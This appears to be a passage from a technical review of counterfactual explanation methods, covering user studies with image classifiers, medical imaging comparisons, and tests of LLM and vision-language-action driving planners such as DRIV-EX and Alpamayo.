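The classifier was an invertible network, which turns a picture into a list of features z and can turn any list of features back into a picture. Its score is w · z + b, with weights w and a constant b. To make a counterfactual, the researchers add a multiple of the weights, αw, to the features, which raises the score by α‖w‖². With w = (3, 4) and α = 0.2, the score rises by 0.2 × 25 = 5. Running the network backwards then gives the edited picture, so the method doesn't need a separate generator.

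They recruited 240 people online and had registered their main hypotheses and tests in advance. One group saw counterfactuals. A second saw examples of concepts that an algorithm had found inside the network. The third saw only a grid of 50 ordinary images, sorted by how confidently the classifier had assigned them to each class. Everyone then judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the classifier. These are the shares of correct answers:

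| Property | Relevant | Counterfactuals (%) | Image grid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | yes | 100.0 | 85.9 |
| Animal colour | yes | 82.3 | 59.2 |
| Block shape | yes | 90.3 | 93.0 |
| Background colour | no | 79.0 | 95.8 |
| Posture | no | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| All five | | 84.5 | 80.8 |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not significant (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, which was hard to see in the grid, but also made more people believe that the background mattered. Sixt and colleagues had not preregistered these comparisons of single properties, which are therefore weaker evidence than the overall result. The concept group got 32.2 per cent right, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

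Even the small overall lead for counterfactuals may be slightly overstated. The researchers excluded people whose written answers showed that they had seriously misunderstood the task, which removed 18 of the 80 people in the counterfactual group but only 9 of the 80 who saw the grid.

This experiment makes OCTET's control group look weak. Sixt and colleagues gave their comparison group 50 images in a useful order, while OCTET's control group got 16. A well-organised set of ordinary photographs might have helped some people find the left-side flaw, especially if photographs with and without a car on the left had been shown side by side.

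### Why people overlook a change or misread it

The written answers in Sixt and colleagues' experiment help explain both kinds of mistake. The counterfactuals changed the background colour only slightly, by 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.662 for the position of the legs. In the counterfactual group, 29 people wrote that the background didn't change. Another 21 noticed the change, of whom 12 concluded that the background was relevant and 9 thought the change was too subtle to matter.

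Here the people who overlooked the change got the right answer, because the background was irrelevant. But they would have missed the flaw if the classifier had depended on a faint change. People need more than the image to tell a small but important change from an accidental one. Showing the same edit without the faint change would help, because the decision would flip back if the change mattered.

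Some participants also expected a relevant property to hold in every case. One reasoned that if colour mattered, all Peekies would have the same colour. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Users of driving classifiers have to deal with similar exceptions, since a car on the left may affect a decision in some scenes and not in others.

Prior knowledge can also keep people from finding a flaw. In the OCTET study, several people who saw counterfactuals but didn't mention the left side wrote about double yellow lines or a car in the right-hand lane. These are sensible reasons not to turn right, and some may actually affect the classifier's decisions. A person who finds a sensible explanation has little reason to keep looking for a strange one. Spanos and colleagues found a large gap between people's expectations and DenseNet's decisions on driving scenes, so common sense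 is a poor guide to how such classifiers decide.

### Showing what doesn't matter

A counterfactual shows what can change a decision, but not which other features are irrelevant. In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) tested a complementary kind of image, called an alterfactual. It changes the irrelevant features as much as possible without changing the decision or the distance to the decision boundary. For a classifier that tells ankle boots from sneakers, an alterfactual might change a boot's colour and pattern but keep its shaft.

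They randomly assigned 131 people to four groups, who saw counterfactuals, alterfactuals, both or neither. Each person predicted the classifier's decision for eight shoes, half of which it had got wrong. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' average accuracy in standard deviations:

| Comparison | d | p |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals and no explanation | 0.28 | 0.258 |
| Alterfactuals and no explanation | 0.79 | 0.002 |
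| Both kinds and no explanation | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Both kinds and counterfactuals alone | 0.69 | 0.006 |

Counterfactuals alone gave no significant benefit, but with about 33 people per group, the data are compatible with anything from a slight harm to a fairly large benefit (d from about −0.2 to 0.8).

Unlike in the OCTET study, participants could see the explanations while making their predictions. If the counterfactual removed a boot's shaft, they could work out that the classifier had called the original an ankle boot. Surprisingly, this didn't help them more. The generator was also trained to make each alterfactual look like the class the classifier had predicted, so alterfactuals may have succeeded partly because they gave an even clearer hint.

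The groups didn't differ significantly when asked which features the classifier used in general. The group without explanations already did well on this question, probably because most people know how boots and sneakers differ. So the experiment shows that alterfactuals can help people predict individual decisions, but it doesn't show that they help people discover an unexpected rule.

### Comparisons with saliency maps in medicine

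The best direct evidence that counterfactuals can beat saliency maps comes from medical images. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) developed a counterfactual method for people without medical training. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment with 118 people that compared such counterfactuals with two saliency methods, LIME and LRP. The counterfactuals did significantly better on every measure, including trust and satisfaction.

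A study with specialists was less encouraging. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists rated how confident they were that a model's predictions were correct. They assessed 240 predictions, once with saliency maps and once with an animation that turned the X-ray into its counterfactual. The animations raised their confidence when the model had correctly found a disease but had no significant effect when it had wrongly reported one. To help people find flaws, an explanation would need to lower their confidence in wrong predictions. Because only two radiologists took part, the result may not hold for others.

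### Satisfaction, realism and simulated people

High satisfaction is also weak evidence that people have understood a model. In the shoe experiment, average satisfaction was nearly the same for counterfactuals, alterfactuals and both together (3.54, 3.65 and 3.58), although accuracy differed. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) also found, using text and tables, that people's ratings of explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them.

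In some recent studies, people judge the images instead of the model. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* measured which edits people preferred. For *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, seven ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to identify a generated retinal image shown with two real ones. These studies are useful for improving a generator, but a realistic or attractive edit may still leave the user with a wrong idea of the classifier.

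Other researchers replace the participants with language models, because studies with people are difficult to scale. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulated users can bypass the explanations. If a language model can predict a classifier's output from the input alone, its accuracy is weak evidence of the explanation's quality. A simulated user may also detect a faint change that most people would miss, a weakness it shares with the oracle in the tests on faces.

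Studies with people needn't be expensive. Colin and colleagues paid about $50 to test one method on one task, and Sixt and colleagues estimated that comparing a new method with their image grid would cost about £1,400.

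## Driving models that reason in language

STEEX and OCTET explain classifiers that answer yes-or-no questions about a single photograph. Many newer driving models plan a path for the car, and some also generate text about the scene. A language-model planner takes a written description of the traffic and outputs a manoeuvre as text. A vision-language-action model takes camera images, generates a written reason, and outputs a trajectory, which is a series of positions for the next few seconds.

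Counterfactuals are still useful for driving models that produce a written reason along with a trajectory, because the reason is itself an output and may not describe what led to the trajectory. Edits to the input can test the reason and reveal causes it omits.

### Editing the words of a scene description

*DRIV-EX* (Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) explains a highway planner called LC-LLM, a language model fine-tuned on descriptions of real traffic. Each description follows a fixed template that gives the car's speed, acceleration, size and recent positions, and the type, speed and distance of each nearby vehicle. The planner outputs a few notable features, a digit for the manoeuvre (keep lane, change left or change right), and the car's position after each of the next four seconds.

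DRIV-EX looks for a small change to the description that makes the planner write a different digit. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers, and represent each token by an embedding. A gradient search can shift the embeddings until the digit changes, but the nearest real tokens often form nonsense. This is the text equivalent of the invisible noise in images. DRIV-EX therefore uses the shifted embeddings only to guide a second language model that rewrites the description:

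1. Start with the embeddings of the original tokens.
2. Find the nearest real token to each embedding, give the resulting text to the planner, and compute the decision loss for the target digit.
3. Shift the embeddings in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Let the second model, which has learned what scene descriptions look like, rewrite the text one token at a time.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 15 rounds. Of the rewrites that flip the decision, keep the one most similar to the original.

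In step 4, the second model picks the token v with the highest value of

fluency score − a · ‖v − search token‖² − b · ‖v − original token‖²

where the distances are between embeddings, and a and b are weights. Here is an invented example in which the original speed is 98 and the gradient search has arrived at the meaningless token "qu":

| Token | Fluency score | Penalty for distance from "qu" | Penalty for distance from "98" | Total |
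|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 93 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| qu | −6 | 0 | 4 | −10 |

The rewrite uses 93, a sensible number that keeps the direction of change the search found. In one of the paper's examples, DRIV-EX adjusted the car's own speed and lowered another vehicle's from 98.21 to 93.21 km/h. The planner then chose a path that leads to a collision after three seconds.

### Fewer flips but more usable ones

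For the main test, Cardiel and colleagues selected scenes in which the recorded driver's path could end in a collision within four seconds but the planner had chosen a safe manoeuvre. The search looked for edits that would make the planner choose the recorded manoeuvre instead. An edit met all conditions if it flipped the decision, fitted the template and scored at least 95 per cent for similarity to the original. Two random scenes score 86.4 per cent on average, and changing a single item gives about 98.9 per cent.

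They compared DRIV-EX with PEZ, an existing gradient search over embeddings that they adapted to the task, on planners built from three language models:

| Planner | Method | Decision flipped (%) | All conditions met (%) | All conditions met and a collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 (75 scenes) | Adapted PEZ | 97.3 | 49.3 | 37.3 |
| Llama3 (75 scenes) | DRIV-EX | 64.0 | 61.3 | 56.0 |
| Mistral (49 scenes) | Adapted PEZ | 98.0 | 42.9 | 36.7 |
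| Mistral (49 scenes) | DRIV-EX | 83.7 | 69.4 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (90 scenes) | Adapted PEZ | 94.4 | 30.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (90 scenes) | DRIV-EX | 58.9 | 34.4 | 22.2 |

On Llama3, PEZ flipped 73 of 75 decisions, but only 37 of its edits met all the conditions. DRIV-EX flipped 48, and 46 of those edits met all the conditions. Its explanations are therefore much more reliable, but it leaves over a third of the decisions unexplained.

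DRIV-EX has almost no advantage on Qwen2.5. Cardiel and colleagues tuned every method on the same 75 Llama3 scenes they used for the comparison. They argue that the settings carried over to the other two planners, but most of those planners' scenes came from the same 75.

An optional last step checks which changes were necessary. A DRIV-EX edit changes 2.8 separate pieces of text on average, so it is practical to restore the original wording in every possible combination and see which versions still flip the decision. This step raised the share of edits that met all conditions from 61.3 to 65.3 per cent.

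### Planted shortcuts and a suspicious sideways speed

Cardiel and colleagues also trained two planners, each on a dataset with a planted shortcut. In one dataset, the vehicle was always a car if it changed to the left lane and always a truck if it changed to the right. In the other, the last digit of the surrounding vehicles' speeds indicated the manoeuvre. On F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, the vehicle-type planner scored 0.95 on data with the shortcut but only 0.59 on ordinary data.

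DRIV-EX found the vehicle shortcut easily. Of 19 successful edits, 17 (89.5 per cent) changed the vehicle type, while other items changed only 8.0 per cent of the time. In 16 of the 19, the change matched the planted rule, for example by turning a car into a truck to get a right lane change.

The digit shortcut was harder to find. DRIV-EX changed the telltale digits in 52.9 per cent of cases, against 5.3 per cent for other tokens, and the new digit matched the rule in 34.0 per cent of all cases. About 64 per cent of the changed digits therefore fitted the rule, compared with about a third expected by chance. The pattern is clear across many edits, but a person reading only a few could easily miss it.

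DRIV-EX produced 33 edits that changed the ordinary Llama3 planner's decision from "keep lane" to a right lane change with a collision. More than half altered the car's sideways speed. In the edits closest to the original text, the rightward speed rose from 0–0.43 km/h to 0.47–4 km/h. Cardiel and colleagues conclude that the planner has learned to use sideways speed as a shortcut for deciding lane changes, and that this shortcut overrides safety.

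That interpretation is only partly convincing. A car that drifts sideways at 4 km/h covers 4.4 metres in four seconds, more than the average lane width of 3.75 metres in this dataset. The edited text therefore describes a car that is already changing lanes, and LC-LLM is designed to predict lane changes. A right lane change is then a reasonable prediction, though it would be a bad plan if another vehicle were in the way. The results for the smallest edits are more suspicious, because a drift of 0.47 km/h moves the car only about half a metre in four seconds.

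To test a repair, Cardiel and colleagues removed the suspicious information from the descriptions and retrained the planner:

| Information removed | Collisions | Lane-change F1 | Forward error (m) | Sideways error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 753 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Sideways speed and acceleration | 736 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| All speeds and accelerations | 631 | 0.90 | 1.33 | 0.55 |

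The repair suggested by the explanations reduced collisions by 17 in 24,000 scenes, or 2 per cent. With only one trained planner per row, this could be chance. Removing all speeds helped more but nearly doubled the forward error, and the explanations had not singled out the other speeds. The collision count is also a rough measure of safety, since 809 of the recorded human trajectories in the same scenes count as potential collisions if the vehicles keep a constant speed.

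DRIV-EX works only on text and needs access to the planner's weights. It also keeps the number of tokens fixed, so it can move a nearby truck but can't add or remove one. OCTET can add cars to an image, but nobody has extended either method to a model that plans a path from images.

### Whether the trajectory follows the written reason

Vision-language-action models generate a written reason after processing the images and before outputting a trajectory, so researchers can edit either the images or the reason. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), at the Korean university KAIST, edited both in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

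They first kept the images fixed and changed the reason. For example, they might replace a reason for steering right with one for steering left. They measured the average distance between the new and old trajectories and subtracted the shift caused by a harmless paraphrase. For scale, they also blanked the camera images. These are the average shifts in metres:

| Model | Reason deleted | Reason replaced with filler | Stated decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
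|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

The presence of a normal reason affected AutoVLA and ORION more than the decision it stated did. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to changes in meaning, but even rewriting the decision moved its path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

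The path may shift only slightly even when a model uses its reason, since steering slightly left instead of slightly right may move the path by less than a metre. Ignoring a false reason can also be safer. If someone replaces "stop for the pedestrian" with "the path is clear", the car should still stop.

For the second test, they erased the object named as the reason in the model's output, along with its shadow and reflections, from every relevant camera frame. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo-1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA. People corrected the outlines of the objects and discarded edits that left visible traces. They left ORION out because most scenes in its dataset lacked a suitable object.

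After the edits, the erased object no longer appeared in the models' stated reasons, which suggests that the text depends on the images. But the trajectory did not always match the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text first described steering right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the text described steering left because of another vehicle, but the trajectory stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues inspected the outputs by hand and don't report how often such mismatches occurred.

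They do give figures for unedited scenes. They took every scene in which the model said it would go left or right and checked on which side its trajectory ended:

| Model and dataset | Trajectory ended on the stated side | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46 |

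The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance. But the endpoint is a strict test for small movements, because a car that steers left around an obstacle on a road that bends right may still end up on the right. AutoVLA's left and right trajectories on DriveLM ended about 7 metres apart, so many of them were probably turns, which are easier to score.

AutoVLA's path nearly always matched its stated direction, but changing the stated decision had little effect on the path. Agreement between the two is therefore not enough to show that the path depends on the stated reason. The scene may lead to both without either depending on the other.

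Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, found an even larger mismatch in the MindDrive model, whose stated speed decision differed from its planned trajectory in 83.5 per cent of frames. Most of these mismatches were probably mild, because the two differed on whether to slow down or stop at all in only 19.8 per cent of frames. The researchers then trained their own model to produce a suitable path for each possible decision in a scene, and the mismatch fell to 1.8 per cent on ten test routes. When they forced a different decision on this model, the trajectory matched it in at least 99 per cent of frames. Training can therefore greatly reduce the mismatch, but a path that matches the decision doesn't show that the stated reason for the decision is true.

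### Testing a stated cause and searching for one

Erasing a chosen object tests a cause that someone has already named. If the model's stated reason for stopping is a pedestrian, but it still stops after the pedestrian is erased, the pedestrian was not necessary for the decision. A counterfactual explanation doesn't need a cause named in advance. It searches for the smallest change that flips the decision, so it can find a cause that the model's stated reason leaves out, such as the coloured gleams on buildings that STEEX found.

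A test also needs a control, because erasing anything may disturb the model. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, fine-tuned small vision-language models to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed in videos of accidents. They then masked the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or part of the background. These are the shares of decisions that changed in three of the models:

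| Model | Cause masked (%) | Irrelevant object masked (%) | Background masked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 45.5 | 46.3 | 47.5 |
| InternVL2-2B | 40.8 | 36.7 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 45.7 | 45.7 | 45.8 |

People's decisions changed mostly when the cause was masked. Masking only the cause would have suggested that it strongly influenced the models. Oh and Lee interpret the results as a lack of causal reasoning, but the masks themselves may have disturbed the models, or the models' answers may vary from run to run. Rerunning the models on the unedited videos would measure that variation. The erasure tests by Manalu and colleagues use more realistic edits but don't include a comparison with irrelevant objects.

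Panda and colleagues erased every object in turn from 210 street scenes, so they did not have to guess beforehand which objects mattered. They ranked the objects by how far each erasure moved the trajectory of Alpamayo 1. In one scene, a tennis racket came first. But when they repeated the experiment with different random seeds, only 39.7 per cent of the top three objects stayed in the top three. A single unexpected object at the top of the ranking is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in the model.

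Erasing one object at a time also misses objects that would each cause the same decision alone. Suppose a car stops if the light is red or if the vehicle ahead has stopped, and both are true. Removing only one leaves the car stopped, so neither seems to matter until both are removed. The busiest scenes in the study by Panda and colleagues had 32 objects, which form 496 pairs and 4,960 groups of three. A search guided by the model's gradients can change several objects together without trying every combination.

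Other work uses "counterfactual" in a different sense and does not search for an edited image that explains a decision. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) describes a driving model that reviews its planned actions and corrects those it flags as unsafe. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests driving models with hypothetical questions in words, such as whether the car could have continued if a parked truck had drifted towards it.

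### When a trajectory counts as changed

Almost any edit moves a predicted path by a few centimetres, so searching for the smallest edit that changes the trajectory requires a rule for which changes count. DRIV-EX avoids this problem because LC-LLM writes a digit before the path. In the training data, that digit corresponds to a sideways movement of more than 0.905 metres, roughly the distance between an average car in the middle of its lane and the line. After DRIV-EX's edits, the digit and the path agreed in 100 per cent of cases for Llama3, 91.8 per cent for Mistral and 90.0 per cent for Qwen2.5.

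For models without such a digit, a rule can convert the path into a decision. Zhang and colleagues label a three-second trajectory as follows:

- **Stop:** the final speed is below 0.5 m/s.
- **Slow down or accelerate:** the speed changes by more than 1 m/s.
- **Keep speed:** anything else.

Suppose a car travels at 8 m/s and changes speed steadily:

| Final speed (m/s) | Distance covered (m) | Decision |
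|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 22.65 | keep speed |
| 6.9 | 22.35 | slow down |
| 0.6 | 12.90 | slow down |

The first two paths end only 30 centimetres apart but count as different decisions, while the last two end more than 9 metres apart and count as the same one. A search for the smallest edit would favour trivial changes like the one between the first two paths, so it should also require the new path to lie well beyond the boundary between decisions.

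The choice of threshold also affects the result. Oh and Lee counted how often a model planned to move sideways. For the same set of trajectories, the share was 8.9 per cent with a threshold of 0.3 metres and 3.5 per cent with 0.8 metres.

Ha and Bender's method for explaining networks that estimate a person's age lets the user choose a target value instead. The search stops when the prediction is within 0.05 of the target on the network's own scale. For a planner, the user could ask what would bring the final speed to zero. But when Ha and Bender adapted ACE to target values, they had to drop its distance term because it kept the prediction from changing enough. They also had to make larger edits than those for classifiers, so explanations of a planner's speed may be less sparse than explanations of a yes-or-no decision.

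Several studies report only how far the path moved, without applying a threshold. Panda and colleagues compare the average of several sampled trajectories before and after each edit, which reduces random variation. But averaging can hide that the samples take different routes. If half pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into it.

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025) change the actions instead of the input. They look for a similar sequence of actions with a better outcome, and test this on diabetes control and a simulated lunar lander. For a car, this method would show what the car should have done differently, but not what in the scene led to its plan.

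### Image searches for complete planners

No method published in 2025 or 2026 seems to search for the smallest realistic image edit that changes an end-to-end planner's trajectory. Gagvani and colleagues come closest with their edited photographs, but they don't adjust an edit to find the point at which the planned path changes.

Computing time is one obstacle. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) aimed to find movements of another vehicle that would make a particular planner crash. Generating five seconds of realistic video for six cameras takes about 1.4 hours on one graphics processor, and one search needs around 60 such videos, or 84 hours. Tracing the planner's gradients back through the video generator would take even more computation.

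They therefore search without images. They copy the part of the planner that chooses the path and train a small network to feed it a map of the road and the surrounding vehicles. Searching for 50 scenes takes about 30 hours in total, and they generate video only for the final scenes. Retraining on these scenes lowered one planner's collision rate in simulation from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent. Scenes made for a different planner gave only about a third of that improvement, so the search seems to find weaknesses specific to each planner.

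This approach is meant to produce training data, but it could also produce explanations if it looked for the smallest change in another vehicle's movement that alters the plan. For example, it could show how close a car must come before the planner brakes. Because the map doesn't include light gleaming off buildings, the approach could not reveal that the planner mistakes a green gleam for a traffic light.

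An image search looks more feasible for a planner with a single camera, such as the one Gagvani and colleagues studied, because the planner processes one image at a time and methods like ACE can already edit single images. With video from several cameras, an edited car would have to look the same in every view and move consistently from frame to frame. ACE, MaskDiME and OCTET were not designed to ensure this.
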